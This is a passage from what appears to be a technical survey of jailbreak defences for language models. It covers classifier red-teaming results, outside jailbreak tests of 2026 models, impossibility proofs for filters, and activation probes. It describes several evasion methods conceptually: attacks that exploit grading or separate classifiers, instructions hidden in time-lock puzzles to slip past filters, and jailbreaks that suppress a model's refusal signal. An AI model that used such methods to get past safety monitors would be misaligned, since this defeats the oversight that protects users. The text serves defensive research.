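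Anthropic paid people to red-team, or attack, a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single attack that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which described an attack that got answers to all ten questions. Nine reports described attacks that got more than six answers. When full detail was required, no attack got more than five.

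The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have deployed it. The hours were therefore spent testing a very strict system. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grading, with long or vague answers that earned points but were of little use.

Sharma and colleagues care about universal jailbreaks because a dangerous project has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly the best participant's rate, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation favours the defender by assuming that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each.

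A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer harmless list, and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it automatically on jailbreaks that included 5,681 built with techniques absent from the training data. The guarded model blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals in real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in their sample of 5,000, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. They chose the thresholds using detection rates on their own jailbreak collection, so the 95% may be slightly too high. Bigger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of transformation all tended to improve detection, which is some evidence that variety in the generated texts helps the classifier generalise.

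### Judging the answer together with the request

The answer "Yes, all sixteen digits, then the date" looks harmless without the question it answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit the separation of the two classifiers, because some harm shows only when the request and the answer are read together. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it.

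This takes more compute, because a fairly large classifier now has to follow every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, better classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage, because a flag there only leads to a second check. In their first cascade, the small classifier passed on about 10% of traffic. It used a third as much compute per exchange as the large one but ran on everything, so it still accounted for 77% of the total.

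The final system therefore uses a probe for the first stage. A probe is a small classifier trained on the guarded model's activations, which the model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training the probe raised a difficulty. An answer labelled harmful usually starts harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for saying so. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and give the averaged score at position $t$, written $\bar z_t$, the weight

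$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

If an answer had two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the weights would be about 0.002 and 0.998, so the harmless opening would hardly affect the training. In a harmless answer, the same weighting penalizes any confident false alarm. A system needs this if one alarm ends the conversation.

When the probe raises an alarm, the system combines its score with the score from a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two make fairly different mistakes, so together they did better on recorded attacks than either alone.

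Each system also faced human attackers, who tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Cost relative to the separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
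| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is harder to judge from so few successes. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, attackers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, in which attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. However, the payments and questions changed between rounds, and the systems guarded different models.

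Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. No such attack had succeeded against the 2025 prototype, which had the same basic design, but this version had a threshold suitable for real use. Its refusal rate was 0.1% on WildChat, compared with the prototype's 44% on Claude.ai. One attack on the exchange classifier also got answers to all eight questions, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme achieved this against the first cascade, but outside experts with automated tools did. The final system withstood about 1,736 hours of attempts.

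A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests. If 100 of those million requests were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 refusals, or four in five, would be mistakes. Mistakes would still be rare enough that most users would never encounter one.

### The same text with two questions

A fixed list of harms doesn't suit every site, because a site for security researchers may allow discussions that a site for teenagers would remove. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the French company Mistral that takes a text and a question about it, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and answers yes or no. An operator can change the policy by changing the question.

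About 4.4 million of its 54.1 million training examples came from rewriting. A language model rewrote a safe text so that it fell into one harmful category, such as violence, but not into a closely related one. The model also wrote a question about each category. The rewritten text appeared in training with both questions, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".

This largely prevents the shortcut that spoiled Abbasi and colleagues' detector. Any quirk of the generating model appears in both examples of a pair, so the classifier can't use it to tell which answer is right and has to compare the text with the question. The protection is incomplete because the team also added "yes" examples for the broader categories above each harm, so text in the generator's style had the answer "yes" more often than "no".

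To measure the effect, Calvi and colleagues built a separate set of categories and tested the classifier on pairs of related harms. The false positive rates below are approximate and derived from their published figures. The inputs counted as harmless in this test are near misses, which may well be harmful in a way the question doesn't ask about.

| Version | Violations caught | Near misses wrongly flagged | F1 |
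|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 46.0% | under 10% | 61.1% |
| With the generated pairs | 95.0% | about 50% | 84.4% |
| Blend of versions | 85.7% | about 13% | 88.7% |

F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, overstates how well the second version performs. About 62% of the test examples were violations, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 77%. The generated pairs made the classifier far more likely to flag an example, and only part of the improvement came from better distinguishing violations from other examples. The final model averages the internal settings of three versions, including one trained without the pairs, and this removed most of the false alarms.

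The model that generated the training pairs also generated this test, which could have raised the classifier's score. On another test, written by different models, the blended version scored 91.3%. A model with 20 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the classifier, scored 94.1%, but it takes much longer because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are good results for a small classifier, but the tests used fixed texts, with no attacker adapting to its answers.

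### Outside tests in 2026

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a comparison of four deployed models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways guided by experts. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's standard was stricter and required an answer to every question.

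| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The differences are far too large to be chance, and they show that developers can stop published techniques if they make the effort. FAR.AI credits several independent layers of protection for the resistance of the models that blocked the attacks, but the test doesn't measure how much the classifiers contributed.

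The two zeros are only limited evidence that the models are secure. If one random combination in 500 worked against a model, a search of 1,000 would still find none about 13% of the time. More importantly, the search could only find combinations of techniques that were already public, and the developers of the guarded models had presumably trained against those. FAR.AI deliberately left out the more resource-intensive attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and does not claim that the two models are secure.

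The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which relays OpenAI's account, the institute found some in every round of testing, all for cyberattacks, and developed some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks reported to it. FAR.AI may therefore have tested a version with those mitigations, in which case the two results don't conflict. The mitigations don't show that another expert would fail to find a new jailbreak.

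The previous model, GPT-5.5, had fared no better. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It took them six hours, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and a configuration problem kept them from checking OpenAI's fix.

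For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A search that large makes it less likely that easy attacks remain. But it explores only the kinds of attack that the search program can produce, and a person with a new idea can try other kinds.

### Proofs that no filter is perfect

*Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, 2024), an unfinished paper, claims that nobody can build a perfect jailbreak classifier and that a weaker model can't consistently tell whether a stronger one has been jailbroken. The argument resembles the classic proofs that no program can answer certain questions about all other programs.

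Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that a consistent system with a finite set of rules cannot prove every true statement if it is rich enough for arithmetic. In the version Vassilev uses, every checker has some truth it cannot establish. He treats a set of guardrails as the checker and an adversarial prompt as the truth it cannot establish, and concludes that for any finite set of guardrails there is a prompt that gets past them. Adding a rule against that prompt creates another finite set, so the same argument applies. The proof has since appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

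The theorem assumes that guardrails behave like a formal system of rules and that language has unlimited ways to express an intention. It applies only to systems that answer some prompts, since a filter that refuses every prompt lets nothing through. Under these conditions, it shows only that a successful prompt exists. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one. The theorem also sets no limit on how long or rare that prompt is, so it holds equally for a filter that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails once in a trillion.

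*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) makes a different argument, based on computing time. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known amount of computation to solve, with no short cut. Suppose an attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. Any fluent text involves many arbitrary choices between equally good words. Because the puzzle looks like random numbers, the attacker can use it to make those choices without making the text look unusual. A model with enough computing time can recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction, but a filter that has to be much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

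Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which every filter that uses less computation than the model fails. They assume that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the filter can query the model but has no access to its internal workings. Real filters do have to use less computation than the models they guard. The proof's weak point is its model, which the researchers built to find hidden puzzles and follow the instructions in them. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that attacks which once looked artificial have caused real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum in 2016. The warning is fair, but the theorem doesn't show that any existing chatbot behaves this way.

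Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that examine answers. For any model, there is another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This matters only where harm is hard to judge, as with a long business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers. They say that filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise, and most people would recognise it in a message that poses as a bank and asks for a card number.

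All of these filters work from outside the model, but the probe in Anthropic's final system reads the guarded model's activations, so the result about prompts doesn't apply to it. If the model has to work out a hidden instruction before following it, the activations may contain some trace of the instruction that a probe could find.

### Raising the cost

Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, quick updates, and plans to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", as Help Net Security quotes him. He does not conclude that guardrails are pointless. Defenders can reach this goal without perfect detection, but they have to make attacks require enough resources to deter would-be attackers.

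By that standard the classifiers have had some success. Someone with $300 could expect to find a universal jailbreak for two of the four models FAR.AI tested, but would probably fail on the other two. Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that hide content from filters. However, the jailbreaks that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 apparently had no such effect, and a few hours of expert time is well within the means of a criminal group.

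Also, only one person has to spend time discovering an attack. If an attack takes 30 hours to find and a thousand people use it, the discovery time averages less than two minutes per person. A defender can keep that average high only by detecting and blocking copies before many people have used them. For that, a classifier that can learn a whole family of attacks from one example is more useful than one that is slightly harder to break.

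## Separating a request's goal from its framing in a model's activations

To answer any of the three scam requests (the blunt one, the one for a novel and the one in Portuguese), a model has to work out that it should write a message in which somebody poses as a bank. Its activations may therefore have something in common across all three. If so, a detector could look for that common feature in the activations instead of looking for one in the text.

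This hypothesis could fail in several ways. The novel version needs a page of fiction around the notice, so the model also has to keep track of the framing, and the activations can't be identical. Information about the goal might be spread over many tokens in a form that a simple detector can't read. A request for a genuine bank notice might also produce nearly the same activations as a request for a fake one.

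### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. Researchers usually choose one layer and one token near the end of the prompt, because the numbers there can reflect everything before it. If $h$ is this list, a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

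$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. The model itself doesn't change.

Suppose $h$ had only two numbers. The first is 1 if the request is for a scam message and 0 if it is for a genuine notice. The second is 1 if the request is set in a novel and 0 if it is plain. (Single activations rarely have such a clear meaning.) Suppose also that every scam request in the training data is set in a novel and every harmless request is plain. The table shows the probability of harm that three possible probes compute, all with $b = -2$.

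| Request | $h$ | $w = (4, 0)$ | $w = (0, 4)$ | $w = (2, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam in a novel (in training) | (1, 1) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Genuine notice, plain (in training) | (0, 0) | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Scam, plain (new) | (1, 0) | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Genuine notice in a novel (new) | (0, 1) | 12% | 88% | 50% |

The first probe detects scams, the second detects novels, and the third detects a mixture of the two. All three fit the training data equally well and would score equally well on new examples of the same two kinds. Common training methods tend towards small weights, so they would produce the mixture.

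### Training on pairs that share a goal or a framing

One remedy is to train on data in which goals and framings vary independently. Farzam and colleagues, who describe a prompt as a goal plus a framing, built such a dataset from harmless requests and published jailbreaks that hide a harmful goal in a scenario. They used GPT-4.1 to write up to ten new framings for each goal and to put up to ten new goals into each framing. For example, one framing asks for help with a film script, and the dataset uses it for both cheating in online exams and protecting one's work from piracy. Including the goals without any framing, the dataset has 6,269 prompts, which form 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 pairs with the same framing.

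The researchers trained a small network that converts a model's activations into two shorter lists, one meant for the goal and one for the framing. Two prompts with the same goal should get similar goal lists, and prompts with different goals should get different ones. For one such pair, let $s^+$ be the similarity of its two goal lists, and let $s_j$ be the similarity between the first prompt's goal list and that of another prompt $j$ with a different goal. The training penalty is

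$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/0.1}}{e^{s^+/0.1} + \sum_j e^{s_j/0.1}}.$$

If the pair has a similarity of 0.9 and there is one other prompt with a similarity of 0.5, the penalty is only 0.018. If the two similarities are the other way round, it is about 4. Framing lists have the same kind of penalty. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{framing}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}}.$$

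The overlap term discourages the two lists from pointing in the same direction, because one of them would then be redundant. The last term requires a second network to rebuild the original activations from the two lists, so that the lists don't lose information.

Farzam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under some other ideal conditions, each list would identify its own factor completely. Each list could still contain information about the other factor, and in practice it contains a good deal. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the goal accounts for 37% of the variation in the goal list and the framing for 18%. In the framing list, the framing accounts for 22% and the goal for 18%.

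### Detecting unusual framings

The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It relies on jailbreaks presenting their goals in ways that harmless prompts don't, rather than on detecting the harmful goal that stays the same through every rewording.

FrameShield uses about 1,200 harmless prompts as a baseline. It finds the main directions that account for 80% of the variation in their framing lists, and ignores those directions. It then measures how many standard deviations a prompt lies from the harmless average along each remaining direction, and adds up the squares. A prompt with values of 1, −0.5 and 3 along three remaining directions would score 10.25. Only about 5% of harmless prompts would score above 7.8 if their values followed a normal distribution, so FrameShield would flag this prompt.

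One version of the detector uses the model's final layer, and the other uses whichever layer in the second half of the model best separates 125 harmful from 125 harmless prompts. Farzam and colleagues compared both with JBShield, an earlier detector that looks for toxic and jailbreak-related concepts in activations. The last column comes from a test that excluded some categories of goal, such as fraud, from the harmless reference set.

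| Model | JBShield, accuracy | FrameShield, final layer | FrameShield, chosen layer | Chosen layer, new categories of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 75% | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 73% | 58% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 60% | 67% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna, 13B | 63% | 76% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral, 7B | 71% | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2, 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 66% | 79% | 94% | 65% |
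| Qwen3, 4B | 70% | 76% | 89% | 75% |

The chosen-layer version was right 81% of the time on average, compared with 67% for JBShield. That is a clear improvement, but still far too low for a busy chatbot. The accuracy and F1 scores give a rough estimate of the false positive rate if about half of the test prompts were harmful, an assumption that fits the published figures. By this estimate, the final-layer version wrongly flagged around 80% of harmless prompts on Llama 2, rather than the intended 5%. The chosen-layer version wrongly flagged between almost none and about a quarter, depending on the model.

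Farzam and colleagues also report that on the original jailbreaks, FrameShield reached 96% accuracy on Llama 3 and LlamaGuard only 60%. These figures don't seem to come from the same mix of prompts. LlamaGuard's accuracy and F1 score fit a test with only harmful prompts, while FrameShield's imply that at most about a fifth were harmful. On the second kind of test, a detector that never flagged anything would be right at least about 80% of the time.

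It is also unclear what FrameShield detects. Many harmful and harmless prompts in the collection share a framing, so a list that described only the framing would be much the same for both. To tell them apart, the detector must use the goal information left in the framing list, or small differences in how GPT-4.1 wrote the scenario around a harmful goal. Farzam and colleagues deliberately left some overlap between the lists because they thought detection might depend on it. Reliance on goal information may explain why accuracy on new categories of goal fell from 94% to 65% for one model and from 81% to 59% for another, since new goals should hardly affect a detector that used only framing. But accuracy rose for three other models.

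Detectors that learn only from harmless data can also mistake unusual prompts for attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes this problem in JailDAM, a detector for models that read images. JailDAM learned from harmless everyday pictures and then flagged harmless medical images because they were different. FrameShield could make the same mistake with an honest user who writes in an uncommon way.

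### Features from every layer

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked for signs of jailbreaks in every layer of eight models. Three were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse. Three were versions of these trained to follow instructions, and one was a Llama model altered to remove its tendency to refuse. The eighth, Mamba, has a different architecture from the rest.

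For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-way table, in which the entry $X_{ntk}$ is the $k$-th number for token $t$ of prompt $n$. They then approximated the whole table with 20 patterns:

$$X_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}.$$

Here $b_{tr}$ describes where in the text pattern $r$ occurs, $c_{kr}$ describes which activations it occurs in, and $a_{nr}$ describes how strongly it occurs in prompt $n$. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers per layer, which a simple classifier, such as the logistic probe above, uses to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

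The classifiers achieved high F1 scores on all eight models, and the two kinds of prompt were already easy to separate in early layers. Kadali and Papalexakis interpret this as evidence that a model encodes adversarial intent soon after it reads the prompt. But a difference in style would produce the same result, and their jailbreaks are mostly role-plays, invented personas and instructions to ignore safety rules, which look quite unlike ordinary questions. Early layers are known to reflect the surface of a text more than its meaning, and the classifiers also separated the prompts in base models, which had not been trained in what to refuse.

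*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives a reason to prefer this explanation. It tested one probe on an early layer and one on a middle layer. The early probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643 but separated two collections of harmless prompts from each other with an AUROC of 0.866, so it had largely learned to recognise topics. The middle-layer probe was much better at detecting harm (0.933), but it could also tell the two harmless collections apart (0.792).

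Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to disrupt jailbreaks. When a layer's classifier gave a prompt more than a 70% chance of being a jailbreak, they skipped that layer. On the Llama model that no longer refused, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled 6 of 100 harmless answers. The 78 include cases where skipping layers only garbled the model's answer. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona prompts that repeated their instructions throughout.

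The results cover a narrow range of attacks. The data contains no jailbreaks from automatic search programs such as GCG or PAIR, whose jailbreaks Farzam and colleagues started from. The training and test jailbreaks both came from Shen and colleagues' collection, so variants of one template may well be in both sets.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A probe meant to detect harmful requests might instead detect that the model is about to refuse. Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, but a model doesn't refuse a successful jailbreak, so a probe that detects refusal would miss the attacks that succeed. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether the two signals can be distinguished in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

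Chat software adds markers after the user's text to show that it is the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of these markers. They had noticed that without the markers, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%, and the other two models also refused less often.

They then calculated the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. The model's mistakes were informative because harm and refusal don't match in those cases. Harmful requests that the model had answered resembled other harmful requests at the end of the user's request, but resembled answered harmless requests at the last closing marker. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the end of the request and refused harmful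 requests at the marker. So the activations mainly reflected harm at the end of the request and refusal at the last closing marker.

Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction for harmfulness, and a similar subtraction at the closing marker gives a direction for refusal. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%.

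To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, the researchers used a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to different answers. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No", which is also typical of a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction shifted the model's answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because the researchers changed the signal and observed how the model's answers changed.

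A jailbreak can therefore reduce the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. In the decision rule Farzam and colleagues propose, a framing similarly changes the weights but not the harm itself. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks that use templates, and some that end in machine-generated text, mainly reduced the refusal signal, while some persuasive rewordings lowered the harmfulness signal too. Retraining the models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful compliance also made them accept harmful requests without changing the harmfulness signal much.

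The team turned this signal into a detector called Latent Guard, which needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. At each of the model's $L$ layers, it compares the activations $h_l$ at the end of the request with the harmful average $\mu_l^{+}$ and the harmless average $\mu_l^{-}$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_l, \mu_l^{+}) - \cos(h_l, \mu_l^{-})\right].$$

Latent Guard flags the request if $\Delta$ is above zero. The table shows Latent Guard's accuracy first, then Llama Guard 3's. The jailbreaks had all worked on the model being tested.

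| Kind of prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with machine-generated endings | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Persuasive jailbreaks | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreak templates | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

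Latent Guard did better in most cases, especially on persuasion, but the results varied a lot between models. On Llama 3 it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the harmless requests. Those requests were difficult because they contained alarming words, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

An attack can succeed without triggering the harmfulness signal. To write a scam message, a model has to represent what the message should contain, but it doesn't have to judge that the message is harmful. If a persuasive framing stops the model from making that judgement, Latent Guard has no signal to detect. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) goes further and argues that internal harmfulness scores can rank successful jailbreaks the wrong way round.

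### Whether probes learn harm or surface patterns

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the strongest criticism of probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on activations from seven models with up to 72 billion parameters, using one harmful and one harmless dataset for each probe. The probes correctly classified at least 98% of held-out prompts from the same datasets.

The probes missed most harmful requests in new datasets. Those trained on BeaverTails caught between 10.5% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. Those trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught between 0% and 15.2%. Using larger models, other layers or more complex classifiers did not consistently improve the results.

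These results are worse than guessing, which suggests that the probes had learned something misleading, probably the form of the sentences. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while the harmless training set, Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions. A probe could separate the two by treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. HarmBench and AdvBench contain mostly instructions, so such a probe would classify nearly all of their prompts as harmless.

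Wang and colleagues ran several tests of whether probes learn surface patterns. They first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on prompts from the same datasets, usually above 95%. Because counting words and phrases works this well, a probe's near-perfect accuracy on such a test doesn't show that it has learned anything about meaning.

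Next, GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence structure, the probes flagged between 0% and 17.3%. For one probe on Llama 3.1, the share flagged fell from 79.4% to 4%.

The first result is strong evidence because the probes still flagged the requests after they were no longer harmful. The second is weaker because these probes tended to pass anything unfamiliar, including most harmful requests from new datasets, and might have passed the reworded requests for the same reason. Rewording the original harmful requests in the same way would help settle this. If the probes passed those too, they must depend on sentence structure.

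The last test used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

The activations may contain information about harm that the probes didn't find. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time, including on the datasets where the probes failed. The models must compute something that distinguishes these requests, at least when asked. Training didn't require the probes to use it, because an easier pattern already separated the training data, as in the example with the novels.

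David and Fomin (2026) combine the two approaches in *Prompted to Discriminate*. After the user's message, they add a short instruction that asks the model to classify the message. They apply a probe at the end of the instruction, then discard the instruction so that it doesn't affect the answer. They tested each probe on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. The instruction raised the AUROC by an average of 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 and 3.2 points on Gemma 4, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5, where the probe already did very well. On HarmBench, the AUROC for Llama rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

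The instruction worked about as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign". The gain apparently comes from the request to classify, not from the mention of malice, so David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harm itself.

Other recent work finds that probes do worse on unfamiliar inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concludes that probes usefully supplement other classifiers for detecting cyber misuse, but that differences between training data and later inputs remain a difficult problem. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors disrupt a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 on clean text. Thresholds may not carry over to new data either. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a threshold meant to block 1% of harmless instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in another collection.

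### A test that separates harm from style

Neither of the February 2026 papers rules out this criticism. Kadali and Papalexakis took their training and test jailbreaks from one source. They didn't compare their features with word counts or test harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Farzam and colleagues tested new categories of goal, but GPT-4.1 wrote the framings in both parts of the test, and they didn't compare their method with word counts either. Their data includes harmless goals in attack framings, so it would allow a better test if they reported the false positive rate for those prompts separately, but they report only one overall accuracy per model.

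*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) recommends a similar check for defences that use probes. The tester combines each attack framing with harmless questions and counts how many the probe flags. If the probe flags nearly all of them, it has learned to recognise the framing. A full test would also include harmful and harmless goals in plain wording, as in the four-row example with the novels. In that example, a probe that detects harm should flag both scam requests and neither of the other two.

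The harmful and harmless goals also have to concern the same topic, or a probe could succeed by recognising the topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 such pairs of requests, using language models to write them and reviewing them all by hand. In a typical pair, one request might ask for help adapting malware for an attack, and the other for help analysing the same malware after an attack. The main test used 70 pairs and five models.

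He trained probes on ordinary data, AdvBench against Alpaca, and applied them unchanged to the pairs. For comparison, he also trained classifiers that use only words or short sequences of characters. The last column gives the results of training on matched pairs instead and testing on different pairs.

| Classifier | AUROC on ordinary test data | AUROC on matched pairs | AUROC on matched pairs after training on such pairs |
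|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Words or characters | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 | 0.954–0.955 |

The text classifiers were almost as good as the probes on ordinary test data but barely better than chance on matched pairs. The probes still ranked the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of those pairs. They had therefore learned something beyond vocabulary, which a reader might doubt from Wang and colleagues' results alone.

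The probes weren't accurate enough to make a usable detector. At thresholds meant to catch 95% of harmful requests, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. On Llama 3.1, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes had flagged at least 40%. A low false positive rate on XSTest therefore doesn't show that a probe can distinguish harmful from legitimate requests on the same topic.

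Training on matched pairs made the probes nearly perfect, and they also did well on pairs from Schwarz's other collections. This suggests that the earlier failures came largely from the training data. But the text classifiers also reached about 0.955 after the same training, so the pairs must contain clues in their wording to which request is harmful. The language models that wrote the pairs may have used certain phrases more often in one kind of request, just as a script put "2026" into Abbasi and colleagues' harmless sessions. In a separate comparison on these pairs, Schwarz found that activations had no measurable advantage over text features.

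A convincing test would therefore use matched pairs that a text classifier can't separate even after training on similar pairs. If a probe could still separate them across several framings and in data from a new source, it would have to rely on something other than vocabulary and style. The results should include the false positive rate at a threshold set beforehand, because a probe can rank harmful requests above harmless ones overall and still flag many harmless ones at that threshold.

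Even a probe that passed this test could use only what is in the prompt. Schwarz points out that whether a request is harmful can also depend on the person's intention and whether they have permission. Two people can send the same question about malware, one to repair a hospital's computers and one to attack them. If the rest of the conversation is also the same, the model's activations will be the same for both.

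## Rules that combine several elements of meaning

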